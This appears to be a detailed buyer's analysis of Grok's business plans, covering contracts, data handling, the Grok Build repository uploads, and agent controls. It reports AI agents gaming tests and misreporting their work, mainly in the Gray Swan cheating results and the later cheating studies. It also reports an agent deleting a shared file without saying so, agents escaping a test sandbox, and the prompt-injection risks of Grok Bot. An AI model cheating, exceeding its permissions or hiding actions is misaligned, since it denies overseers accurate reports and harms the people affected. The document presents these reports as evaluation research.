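xAI advertised "no training on it, ever", and its contract at the time came close to that. xAI undertook not to train its models on prompts or answers, or to develop new products from them. In a version from December 2024, SpaceXSI had allowed exceptions that both sides agreed in writing, but the 2025 version no longer contained those words. In May 2026, SpaceXSI, which the contract still called X.AI LLC, ruled out training any AI system on customers' content and attached no conditions.

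In October, SpaceXSI kept the ban but made it "subject to disclosures to Customer and Customer-controlled user settings", without defining either term. This may mean only that a customer can choose to allow training, which would fit an older practice. In its *Enterprise FAQs*, SpaceXSI says it does not train on business data but sometimes offers free credits to customers who let it. The page is dated 25 February 2025, so xAI was probably already making such offers when it used the word "ever" in its advertisement. Customers who allow training in exchange for credits have little to complain about, but the advertisement did not mention that option.

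The clause could also allow something less welcome. A customer "controls" a setting even if the company switches it on by default. SpaceXSI could add a switch called "Help improve Grok", turn it on for every team and mention it in the documentation. A firm whose administrator missed the notice might then have lost its protection without agreeing to anything. This is only a possible reading, and SpaceXSI may never act on it. But the clause leaves several things unclear:

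- whether a disclosure is enough on its own, without a setting
- whether the administrator or each employee controls the setting
- whether permission would also cover old conversations

An Enterprise customer can ask for an order form with an unconditional ban. The form should state that it overrides the standard terms, because in the 2025 and May versions those terms took precedence in any conflict unless the order stated otherwise. A Grok Business customer who buys online can do little except check the settings regularly.

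### What the company may keep

The training ban covers what customers type and what Grok answers, but not de-identified data, from which the company has removed whatever would identify the customer. Before October, the terms did not specify how thorough this removal had to be. Suppose an engineer asks Grok why a new pump keeps failing, and the company deletes the names of the engineer and the employer. The remaining text still describes the pump, and the company could have argued that it was free to train on that text.

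SpaceXSI largely closed this gap in October by requiring that de-identified data neither contain nor reveal any customer content. The number of questions about pumps that Grok answers in a week would qualify as de-identified data, but the engineer's question would not.

All three versions require the company to delete customers' content within 30 days. In the two later versions, the 30 days start when the session ends. Taken literally, this would mean deleting saved chats and the files in Projects after a month, which few customers would want. The October version lets the company announce other periods in its documentation or in the product, and lets customers choose their own.

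The company decides when the exceptions for safety and security apply. In 2025, xAI could keep content it had flagged as a possible breach of its rules. Since May, it has been able to keep whatever is "reasonably necessary" for purposes such as preventing abuse, though only the minimum and only while the reason lasts. SpaceXSI says in its FAQ that it uses automated classifiers to look for breaches. A few authorised employees may also review a customer's data "when legally required", which the company takes to include investigating misuse.

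Customers who want none of this need zero data retention (ZDR). With ZDR, xAI deletes a prompt and its answer once it delivers the answer, and no later than an hour after the model finishes. It keeps no logs or backups, even for safety or legal purposes, so a customer who later needs a conversation for a lawsuit must have saved a copy.

ZDR limits what xAI stores, but the text is still sent to its servers. The terms describe ZDR as an option for the API. It would not suit the ordinary assistant well, because employees expect to find their earlier chats there. ZDR is not always permanent at other companies, either. Axios reported that Anthropic began keeping data from two of its new models for 30 days, although several enterprise customers had ZDR agreements.

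### Personal data in an ordinary office

The contract matches the product least well on personal data, which European law defines as any information about an identifiable person, such as a customer's name in an email.

At launch, customers had to agree not to submit "large or routine volumes" of personal data. They also could not submit any sensitive, medical or payment card data without a separate agreement. Yet the main new feature xAI advertised was a search through a company's Google Drive, where many firms keep CVs, customer lists and payroll files. A customer who used it as advertised could easily have broken the contract.

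Under the October terms, customers promise not to intentionally submit personal data except through the ZDR version of the API, and to make reasonable efforts to stop their staff from doing so. SpaceXSI repeats this restriction in its data processing addendum. But in the same terms it accepts that customers may submit personal data to its services and agrees to process it on their behalf, which is hard to reconcile with the restriction.

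A recruiter who pastes two CVs into an ordinary Grok chat to compare them seems to put the employer in breach of the contract. SpaceXSI is unlikely to pursue a paying customer for that, especially while it sells connectors to customer databases. The clause would matter more after a leak, when SpaceXSI could argue that the CVs should never have been entered. A European employer should get written permission for its intended use before it buys seats.

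### Suspension, refunds and damages

The May terms were harsh on customers who paid in advance, because xAI could terminate at its sole discretion and owed no refund. A firm that had paid $14,400 for a year of forty seats, at $30 a month each, would have lost $12,000 if xAI had closed its account after two months.

To end a contract, SpaceXSI must now give 30 days' notice and return the unused part of the fee. Customers can also leave with 30 days' notice, but they usually get money back only if SpaceXSI has broken the contract. They also keep paying while SpaceXSI has their account suspended.

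For most claims, the firm with forty seats could recover at most $14,400, a year's fees. Breaches of confidentiality are an exception, and SpaceXSI treats prompts and answers as confidential, so it could owe more than that for a leak. But the terms also exclude indirect losses, including lost profits, which would be most of the damage if a rival read a firm's bid for a contract and undercut it. The October version lifts the exclusion for gross negligence, fraud and wilful misconduct, and gives customers two years and a day to bring a claim instead of one year.

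The October version is better for customers than the May one on refunds, suspension for misuse and anonymous data, but worse on training, the subject of xAI's best-known promise.

### SOC 2, HIPAA and GDPR

Customers often ask for a SOC 2 report before they trust a supplier with their data. An independent accounting firm writes the report, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The supplier describes its system and its controls, such as who may open the database and how it responds to a break-in, and the auditor examines them. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing.

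For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Suppose a supplier has a rule that employees lose database access on the day they leave. For Type I, the auditor would check that the rule and the procedure make sense. For Type II, the auditor might also pick 25 people who left during the period and check when each lost access.

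In June 2026, SpaceXAI claimed to have both Type I and Type II audit reports for Grok Business and Grok Enterprise. A Type II report is useful evidence that a company follows its own security procedures, but it covers only the systems the company describes, and the auditor does not check every advertising claim. A tool could copy far too much data into a storage bucket and still pass if the bucket was encrypted and only the right people could open it. A buyer should ask to see the report and check which products and period it covers, and which failures the auditor found.

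SpaceXAI also put "HIPAA" and "GDPR" at the top of its business page. HIPAA is the American law on the privacy of health records, and the US government does not certify products under it. In its FAQ, SpaceXAI says only that it can support customers' compliance "under some circumstances". Its terms require a separate agreement, and customers must send patient data through the ZDR version of the API. A clinic that let its doctors paste patient notes into Grok Business chats would be breaking the contract.

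GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, requires an employer to have a contract with any company that processes personal data for it. SpaceXSI's addendum is meant to be that contract, but it also commits customers to using only the ZDR version of the API, so it is of limited help to a firm that has bought ordinary seats.

### How Grok Build uploaded whole repositories

In July 2026, a researcher who publishes as cereblab recorded what the coding assistant Grok Build was sending. Programmers start Grok Build in a folder on their computer and ask it to explain or change the code there. (The code editor Cursor took the same name in November.)

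That folder is usually a repository, which holds the current files and a history of earlier versions recorded by the program Git. The history can be more sensitive than the current files. If a programmer saves a password in the code in January and deletes it in February, the January version still contains it.

In the original report, cereblab (2026), in *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, describes the method in enough detail for others to repeat it:

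1. cereblab installed mitmproxy, a program that records traffic between a computer and the internet, and set up the computer so that mitmproxy could decrypt what Grok Build sent.
2. cereblab planted fake passwords and unique marker phrases in test files. If a marker turned up in the recorded traffic, the file had left the computer.
3. cereblab told Grok Build to reply "OK" and not to open any files.
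4. cereblab extracted the upload from the recording and used Git to rebuild the repository from it.

Grok Build uploaded the entire repository, 47 files with their history, including a marked file that it did not need to open. The same thing happened with a second, unrelated repository.

In another test, cereblab measured how much data Grok Build uploaded from a 12 GB repository of random files that the model never read. Grok Build sent 192 KB to the model and, over a separate channel, 5.1 GB to xAI's storage bucket at Google. The upload was still running when cereblab stopped recording.

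Grok Build also sent passwords without hiding them. When it read a settings file with a fake password, it sent the password to the model and put it in an archive for storage. Turning off "Improve the model", the setting that controls training, did not stop the repository upload.

cereblab was careful about what this proved. The recordings show that the company received and stored the code, but not that it trained on the code or that any employee read it. cereblab also withdrew an earlier conclusion that the largest uploads had failed, after finding that the first measurement had missed part of the traffic.

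Any coding assistant that runs in the cloud has to send some code to its servers. But The Hacker News (2026) reported that in cereblab's comparison, neither Anthropic's Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex uploaded the repository. Google's Gemini didn't upload it in a short test either, but it hit a usage limit before cereblab could finish a realistic test.

The security firm Cantina independently reached the same result. Cantina's *Every agent will have a grok build moment* describes running Grok Build with all of the assistant's tools switched off, so that the model could not read any files. A separate background collector still packed up the repository and its history. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes a user who started Grok Build in their home folder and saw it upload login keys, a password manager's database, documents and photos.

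### The company's reply

The uploads stopped before most users had heard of them. On 13 July, cereblab repeated the test six times with the same version of Grok Build and recorded no uploads to storage. SpaceXAI had changed a setting on its servers, and later said it had switched off default retention from 12 July.

SpaceXAI said on X that for teams with zero data retention (ZDR), "no trace and code data is ever retained". It said the same applied to people who used Grok Build with an API key under ZDR, and that everyone else could type /privacy to stop the company from keeping their data and to delete what it already had.

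cereblab tested the command and found that it controlled only what the company kept. It did not stop Grok Build from sending data. CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026) quotes cereblab's further complaint that the command worked for one session at a time, and that collection should have been off by default.

Musk went further than the company's statement, promising that everything users had uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". In another post, according to CBINEWS, he asked users to keep sharing data because some of it helped with debugging.

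On 15 July, SpaceXAI published the source code of Grok Build. It said it had kept data by default for "non-ZDR users" during the early beta, and had respected the choice of anyone who disabled uploads. The second claim is hard to reconcile with cereblab's test unless the company meant some setting other than "Improve the model". Cantina accepts the company's account and says it fits what Cantina observed, but does not name the setting.

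Opinions differ on how open the company was. Cantina, which sells security services, thought the response set a standard for the industry, and publishing the whole program was more than many companies would have done. The Hacker News pointed out that SpaceXAI had replied only on X, without a security advisory, and had not explained why it collected whole repositories, how long it kept them or how many people were affected. The Hacker News's criticism is more useful to a customer, because none of those things can be learned from the published code.

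### Did the uploads reach Business customers?

They probably did. SpaceXAI listed the coding assistant under both the $30 plan and Grok Enterprise in June, so customers' programmers had access to it. But cereblab used consumer accounts, and nobody has published a test with a Business seat.

The best evidence is the company's own phrase, "non-ZDR users", which fits a Business team without ZDR. SpaceXAI did not list ZDR among the features of the $30 plan, and the May terms offered it only for the API. The company was trying to reassure business accounts that week, but it reassured only those with ZDR. If it had exempted all business accounts, it would surely have said so then.

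It is less clear whether the uploads broke the contract with those customers. Nobody has shown that the company broke the training ban. But under the May terms, it could store customers' content only to provide the service, to enforce its rules, or for safety and compliance. Grok Build did not need a copy of the repository to reply "OK", so a customer would have a decent argument that the company had exceeded its rights. The company also had to delete the content within 30 days unless an exception applied, but a customer would need the company's records to find out whether it did.

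### Has the company deleted the data?

Outsiders could not confirm the deletion in July. About two hours after SpaceXAI announced it, Cantina checked the storage system for archives that Grok Build had uploaded, and the system still had records of some of them. Cantina could not retrieve any code. The company may not have finished deleting the files, or the system may have kept a list of files that no longer existed. On 14 July, cereblab also described the deletion as unconfirmed.

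Cantina published a script that lets users check their own computers for signs of past uploads and test whether the storage system still recognises those uploads. Even if it does not, backups or other copies could remain. An auditor would need access to the company's storage to rule those out.

The published code is better evidence about the future. The Hacker News reported that a later version, 0.2.99, still contained the upload code, so SpaceXAI could have turned it on again from its servers. Willison found remnants of the upload system in the code SpaceXAI released on 15 July, but they seemed to be disabled, including a function that now only returns an error. Programmers can check this themselves if the version they install matches the published code.

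Deletion also doesn't protect a password that someone may already have copied. The Hacker News advised anyone who had used the tool to replace every password and key in the repository, including those removed from the current files but still in the history.

### Apps that anyone could open

A different problem became public in November 2026. Grok users can build small web apps by describing them in a chat, then publish them at an address ending in grok.me. This feature is also called Grok Build. The security firm Claroc found 37,571 of these apps online. According to 凤凰网's *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026), 35,578 of them (94.7%) opened without a login.

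Most of the open apps were harmless games, calculators and simple web pages, but Claroc estimated that 650 to 800 contained private data. *Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a list of more than 3,500 employees of a hospital group, an intensive care patient's laboratory results, and a timekeeping app with 18 accounts and their passwords in readable form. Employees of SpaceXSI and X had built 24 of the open apps. One showed a sales map with 594 customer accounts, and another showed a confidential advertising proposal from X to a US federal agency.

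The cause was probably the sharing menu, which was already set to "Anyone with the link" when Claroc published an app from its own paid account. The random characters in the addresses make them hard to guess, but some internet services record the addresses people visit and let others search them.

SpaceXSI replied that apps stay private until their creators share them, that publishing takes several steps, and that its employees' accounts start with "Only you" selected. If so, either 24 apps by its own and X's staff were open despite that setting, or their creators had a different one. SpaceXSI took those apps down after Claroc reported them, but by 12 November it had not announced what it would do about other users' apps. An employer whose staff build apps with Grok can check whether those apps are public by having them open each link in a browser where they are not logged in.

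## Did the image scandal and Grok's own behaviour matter to business buyers?

When xAI launched its business plans, X users were already using Grok to undress people in photographs. They replied to a picture of a real woman or child with a short request, and Grok publicly posted the altered version. VentureBeat dates the first cases to May 2025 and says the problem worsened in late December, when the targets included Bollywood actors, influencers and children.

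Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced 23,000 or more child sexual abuse images. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which examined a random sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok posted on X over eleven days. From that sample, it estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. An estimate from a sample is too uncertain to be stated as a minimum, and some of those 23,000 images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. But even if the estimate were five times too high, Grok would have produced more than 400 such images a day.

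On 1 January, Grok's account posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two underage girls. Hours later, it posted a denial that the picture had ever existed. Neither post is good evidence of what happened, because a language model can write a confession or a denial equally well, depending on the prompt. That unreliability matters to any company that plans to let Grok answer its customers.

Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X's safety account first warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user.

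The restrictions did not work completely. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, says Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

### What the regulators did

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed a day later. Both restored access by early February. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop producing such images. French authorities were also investigating.

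Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a case against X in January. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The News International reported that by 14 October Ofcom had begun to decide whether X had broken the law. Ofcom had also narrowed the case to focus on illegal content and how X handles complaints, because X had changed its systems after Ofcom found that some users could see pornography on X without verifying their age.

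A week later, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told members of parliament that X "has changed". The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) also records him saying that Ofcom did not know what Grok had done to produce the images "until we got into the investigation". If a regulator with 450 people working on online safety could not tell from outside what Grok had done, a company's purchasing department has little chance of doing so.

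The European Commission opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. On 3 December, Vergnolle still described it as a test of whether the EU could enforce its existing rules. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in images took effect that week, so a repeat of the scandal could now breach a second law.

### Is the public Grok a separate product?

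Techzine wrote that the image scandal had fairly little to do with business use, which is mostly about text. VentureBeat also treated the chatbot on X as apparently separate from the business plans. They are right in the narrow sense that the pictures came from a public network and no customer's files leaked. Grok Build's later uploads did involve customers' data, but they were unrelated to the images.

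The products still overlap, because the $30 plan also came with image tools. If an employee gives Grok a colleague's photo from the staff directory and Grok edits it to show her in underwear, the employer has a harassment case involving an account it pays for. X announced its January restrictions for Grok's account on the social network, so buyers should ask whether they also apply to business seats and whether an administrator can turn off the image tools.

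The same company also decides how cautious Grok is in both places. Musk has long advertised Grok as less censored than its rivals. Techzine pointed out that in an office this can simply mean fewer guardrails, and that business customers presumably want an assistant that nobody can talk into producing offensive text.

The legal trouble could also have affected paying customers directly. A firm that bought seats on 2 January may have found eight days later that staff in its Jakarta office could not open Grok, which encryption and a separate data plane would not have prevented.

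VentureBeat called Grok a branding liability for companies and expected the most resistance in finance, healthcare and education. EMARKETER's *Grok Business launches enterprise subscriptions amid deepfake controversy* judged that the risk to a large buyer's reputation might outweigh Grok's technical appeal, although it thought the plans had some value for small and medium-sized firms. EMARKETER also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to use the scandal to sell themselves as the safer choice.

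The scandal probably hurt Grok Enterprise more than Grok Business, because large buyers are more likely to have to justify their choice to others. If a haulage firm with six employees uses Grok to write quotations, its customers won't know. But a school has to explain its choice to parents, and the person responsible for child protection may well have a say.

### What buyers did

These articles, published around the launch, predicted what buyers would do. None of them names a company that turned Grok down because of the images.

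At least one very large customer, the Pentagon, was not put off by the scandal. On 12 January, while Grok was blocked in Indonesia and Malaysia, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would put it on its networks. But the Pentagon already depended on Musk's rockets and satellites and does not have to worry about losing customers, so a bank or a hospital might decide differently.

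The effect is hard to measure from sales figures either, because xAI launched the plans in the middle of the scandal and there are no earlier sales to compare with. A hospital group that dropped Grok from its shortlist in January would have had no reason to announce it. xAI probably lost some large customers because of the scandal, but any number would be a guess.

### How reliable are the models?

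Buyers also have to consider how Grok behaves when their own staff use it. In July 2025, before the launch, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, including praise for Hitler.

That year, the security firm SplxAI attacked Grok 4, one of the models xAI later offered to businesses, to see how easily it would misbehave. The result depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake* reported that SplxAI found Grok 4 "not suitable for enterprises" without substantial security instructions.

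With a basic system prompt, Grok 4 scored about 91% on security, 99% on safety and 86% on "business alignment", which roughly means sticking to the job the business gave it. With SplxAI's own stricter instructions, the business alignment score rose to 98%. SplxAI sells such instructions, so it had an interest in this result. Still, it matters who writes the instructions. A company that uses Grok through the API can write its own system prompt, while one that buys seats depends mainly on xAI's.

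xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, says that the model is not intended for high-risk uses, such as making decisions in medicine, law or finance, unless people oversee it and experts check the results. By September the company was advertising its next models for some of the same professions. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports a score of 19.6% on a test of legal work by agents, against 6.7% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 2.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok was well ahead of the two rivals and still failed four tasks out of five.

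Cross (2026), in *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success*, advises companies to plan for about five attempts per successful legal task. That may be too optimistic, because an agent that misunderstands a rule may fail the task every time. A lawyer would also have to read all five attempts to find out which, if any, was right.

Cross cites a test of factual questions by the firm Artificial Analysis, in which Grok 4.7 answered 47% correctly and had a "hallucination rate" of 29%. This rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. Out of 100 questions, Grok would get 47 right and about 15 wrong, and would mostly decline to answer the other 38. The questions are deliberately hard, so staff should see fewer errors in everyday work, though wrong answers may look just like right ones.

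Safeguards against deliberate misuse were another weak point. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) ranked Grok 4.5's safeguards last among four leading models. SpaceXAI says it built entirely new safeguards for Grok 4.7, and that only 3.3% of risky requests got through on HackerBench, its own test of cybersecurity misuse. That would be a real improvement, although the company both wrote the test and reported the score. The test is also about users with bad intentions, while most employers will worry more about what Grok does when an honest employee gives it an ordinary task.

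### How often Grok cheats

Gray Swan, a security startup, tests this directly. On 1 December 2026, it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of its safety tests. One measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to appear successful without doing the job properly.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated working environments and repeated every variant five times. Gray Swan counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated its purpose, or did something it had no right to do. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

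Gray Swan tested 20 models, and Grok 4.7 had the second-worst result:

| Model | Company | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

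Even the four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did better than Grok, with rates between 16.6% and 44.1%.

The figures are imprecise because the test used only 25 scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 7.8%, and Grok's range is probably wider. But no reasonable margin of error would close the gap between 50.9% and 0.8%. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers. This is a possible conflict of interest, which its written policy is meant to address.

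Gray Swan presumably chose scenarios that offer an easy way to cheat, and much office work offers none, so the result does not mean that Grok would cheat on half of a company's tasks. For example, an employee who asks Grok to summarise a contract may get a bad summary, but that task has no score for Grok to tamper with.

The figure is also an average over very different situations. Grok could have cheated about half the time in every scenario, or nearly always in half of them and almost never in the rest, and a buyer would plan differently for each possibility. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes free results for each environment, so a company can look up the ones closest to its own work.

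A model's cheating rate also does not predict how it will do on other safety tests. Gray Swan tests prompt injection too, the hidden-instruction attack that Enterprise Vault cannot stop. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that two Gemini 4 models did best on that test, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheat less. A company that wants Grok to read email from strangers should look up the prompt-injection results separately.

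### Agents that can act

Cheating matters most when an agent can change things. SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.7 to work with Grok Bot, an agent launched in August 2026 that has its own cloud computer and signs in to the user's applications. An accountant might tell such an agent to reduce the list of unmatched invoices to zero by Friday. The agent should find the payment for each invoice, but it could cheat by writing the invoices off, which would also empty the list.

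Gray Swan tested the model in its own environments, so the rate for Grok Bot in a real accounts department could be higher or lower. The product may contain extra checks, and the employer can restrict its permissions, but real applications may offer shortcuts that the tests didn't cover.

Some people, including Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, take cheating on minor tasks as a warning about more serious ones. There is some evidence for this. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. That makes Grok's score more worrying, but it does not show that Grok learned its habits in the same way.

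A low cheating rate in a test does not guarantee good behaviour either. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, while trying to get a better result on a security test. Less than five months later, OpenAI's newest model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test.

Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs when no rule forbade it, and in 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more when told not to, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test system. These were hacking exercises, in which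 looking for a way around an obstacle is part of the job, so clear rules, which are easy to add, may work better in an office.

Asking the agent afterwards is less useful. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute caught all five of the leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. The accountant should therefore not rely on the agent's report that the invoices match. Comparing a sample of them with the bank statement would be safer, and giving the agent an account without permission to write anything off would be safer still.

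## How have the plans and their prices changed since the launch?

By early September 2026, SpaceXAI had delivered some form of each of the three improvements that xAI promised at the launch (more connections, adaptable agents and better sharing). The cheapest seat still cost $30. In October, the company made Grok part of a wider subscription. OpenAI has cut its prices for companies since the launch.

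### More connections and finished documents

By June, SpaceXAI let companies add their own connectors to the ready-made ones for applications such as Salesforce and Slack. To add one, a company sets up a server that uses MCP (Model Context Protocol), a common standard for linking AI assistants to other software. For example, a wholesaler with a stock system built in-house could connect it to Grok so that sales staff can ask what is in the warehouse.

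Grok, by then running on Grok 4.3, could also produce slides, documents and spreadsheets. An analyst who asks for a budget can get an Excel file with formulas, which is easier to check than a total in a chat because the analyst can click on the total and see how it was calculated.

The promise of better sharing is harder to judge. The controls that SpaceXAI documented in June are useful because they let administrators decide what staff may share, but they don't improve sharing itself. The agents improved it more clearly, since one employee can build an agent for a whole team.

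### How Grok Bot works

Agents took the longest to reach the company plans. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026) dates the beta version of Grok Bot to 11 August, more than seven months after the plans launched. Grok Business is not among the plans it lists, and large companies had to join a waiting list until 3 September. By early November, a Grok Business seat also included Grok Bot, according to Cursor's *Plans and billing*. How much an employee could use it depended on the type of licence.

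A Bot is an agent that an employee creates for a particular job and messages like a colleague. The employee can teach it by doing the job once while it follows along. The Bot saves the steps as a routine, which it can run alone after any corrections. This roughly fulfils the promise of adaptable agents.

xAI's *Grok Bot security* describes the technical side. Suppose that Dana, who works in accounts, wants a Bot to find late invoices and send reminders:

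1. **Request:** Dana types the task into the app on her phone. The app sends it to the servers of Cursor, a code editor that SpaceX has bought, and these apply her employer's rules.
2. **Model:** The servers choose a language model for the task. It may be Grok or another company's model, and neither Dana nor her employer can choose.
3. **Work:** The Bot opens a browser on a computer in Cursor's cloud and signs in to the accounting software as Dana. The system fills in her saved password without showing it to the model.
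4. **Review:** Before a risky step, such as sending an email, a second model called Auto Review assesses it. Auto Review can let the step go ahead, stop it or ask Dana.
5. **Approval:** If Auto Review asks, Dana sees the proposed action. She can allow it once, allow it always or refuse.

SpaceXAI's September announcement, *Grok Bot for Enterprise*, said that each Bot runs on its own computer. xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, updated on 12 November, says that each person's Bots share one computer. The second account is the one to use for planning because it is more detailed and includes instructions for administrators.

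Dana's cloud computer is a virtual machine with its own memory and operating system, which keeps her colleagues' Bots out. But if Dana has a second Bot that reads trade news, it can use the browser where the first Bot is logged in to the accounts. A hidden instruction on a news site might then get the second Bot to access the invoices. xAI advises employees to log out of accounts that a Bot no longer needs, and to set up a separate Cursor user for work that requires its own computer.

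Employees can also share a Bot with their team. Each colleague's chat with it stays private, but any files, applications and secrets the owner adds are available in every chat. If a personnel manager gives a shared Bot the salary list so that it can answer questions about pay grades, the manager has in effect given the list to everyone who can use the Bot.

### What a Bot can reach

SpaceXAI advertised that a Bot "has no access by default". This is true of accounts, because a Bot can use only those that the employee or the team connects. It normally acts with the employee's own rights, so it can't open anything that the employee can't.

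A Bot's computer can connect to any website unless an administrator sets a network policy, which only Enterprise customers can do. A malicious document could therefore trick a Bot into sending data to an address the employer has never heard of, if Auto Review and the employee let it through.

Payment cards are another exception. The model never sees a saved password, but in the Grok Bot app it can see the number and security code of a saved card because it has to type them in at checkout. It can then pay without a separate approval for each purchase. Employees who want to approve every payment can avoid this by not saving a card.

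### What an administrator can restrict

Large customers get far more control than small ones:

| Control | Team plan | Enterprise | Initial setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn Grok Bot off for everyone | No | Yes | On for teams, off for Enterprise |
| Limit which websites Bots can reach | No | Yes | All websites open |
| Stop staff from turning Auto Review off | No | Yes | Staff may turn it off |
| Stop Bots from working on employees' own computers | Yes | Yes | Each employee decides; the Bot asks every time unless told otherwise |
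| Stop staff from publishing Bot templates outside the company | Yes | Yes | Publishing allowed for teams, blocked for Enterprise |
| Record what Bots do | No | Yes | Off |
| Delete old Bots and messages automatically | No | Yes | Off |

The first row is the most surprising because a firm that buys 25 team seats for a chatbot also gives 25 people an agent, Grok Bot, that can act in their accounts, and its administrator has no switch to prevent this. Grok Bot does stay off for teams that use an older privacy setting, "Privacy Mode (Legacy)". The administrator can also write rules for all Bots, such as never moving company data to personal accounts. But these rules are instructions to a language model, and Grok 4.7's cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests is a reason not to rely on them alone.

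Enterprise administrators should make Auto Review compulsory before they let staff share Bots. If they don't, a shared Bot runs without Auto Review in chats where nobody can answer a request for approval. Even when it is compulsory, Auto Review does not cover some actions, such as a Bot changing its memory or most of its settings.

Website restrictions have gaps too. An administrator can block up to 50 sites by name, but xAI calls this "best effort, not a security boundary", because a Bot can still reach a site through its numerical address. A list of permitted sites is stricter, but connectors run on Cursor's servers rather than on the Bot's computer, so the list doesn't apply to them until the administrator turns on a separate switch. Blocking a connector also doesn't block the matching website, so if a company blocks the Google Drive connector, Dana's Bot can still open Drive in its browser.

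All the cloud computers are in the United States, so a European employer will want to check with its data protection officer that this is acceptable before anyone connects a mailbox.

### What an administrator can audit

Enterprise customers get two kinds of record that small teams don't. The audit log shows administrative events, such as who created a Bot, connected an application or set up a routine. Action Recording covers what the Bots did, including the commands they ran, the pages they opened and the approvals they received. Cursor keeps these recordings for 90 days, and a company that wants its own copy has to set up an export.

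Action Recording leaves out most of the content. When a Bot operates a program by clicking and typing, it records the number of actions and screenshots and the length of the session, but not the screenshots or the text. Suppose Dana's Bot writes off forty unpaid invoices instead of chasing them. The recording might show that the Bot spent six minutes on the accounting website, just as it would if the Bot had done the job properly.

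To find out what happened, the employer would have to check the accounting software's own history. The write-offs would probably appear under Dana's name, because the Bot was signed in as her. xAI presents this as an advantage because every action belongs to a named person, but it helps Dana less if she has to show that she didn't make the write-offs herself. A separate account for the Bot would keep its actions apart from hers.

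### Cursor and The X Subscription

The purchase of Cursor changed the business plans more than any new model did. Programmers use Cursor to write software with agents, and many companies already paid for it by the seat. Grok Bot runs on Cursor's servers, and administrators manage it from Cursor's dashboard. The purchase also gave SpaceX a second product to sell to the same customers.

On 12 October it combined the two. SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026) describes a single subscription that covers Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and the paid features of X. Individuals can buy a Plus plan for $8 a month, which leaves out Grok Bot. Companies choose from three more expensive types of seat, which cost the same as the individual plans, and can mix them within a team. Cursor's *Team Pricing* gives the allowances:

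| Team seat | Price per month | Weekly usage | Price for the same usage as one Premium seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $30 | 1 | $30 |
| Super | $100 | 3.75 times Premium | $26.67 |
| Ultra | $200 | 12.5 times Premium | $16 |

Ultra is good value for someone who uses all of it, such as a programmer who runs several agents all day, but a waste of $170 a month for an employee who writes a few letters a week.

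The allowance refreshes weekly. SpaceXSI calls it a "shared pool", but it is shared between products, not between employees. Dana can use hers for chats, images, Grok Bot or code, but if she runs out on Wednesday, she can't use what a colleague on holiday has left. Only Enterprise customers can pool usage across their staff. On a team plan, Dana has to wait for the next week or draw on a balance the company has prepaid. An administrator can cap this extra spending each month, both for the whole team and for each person.

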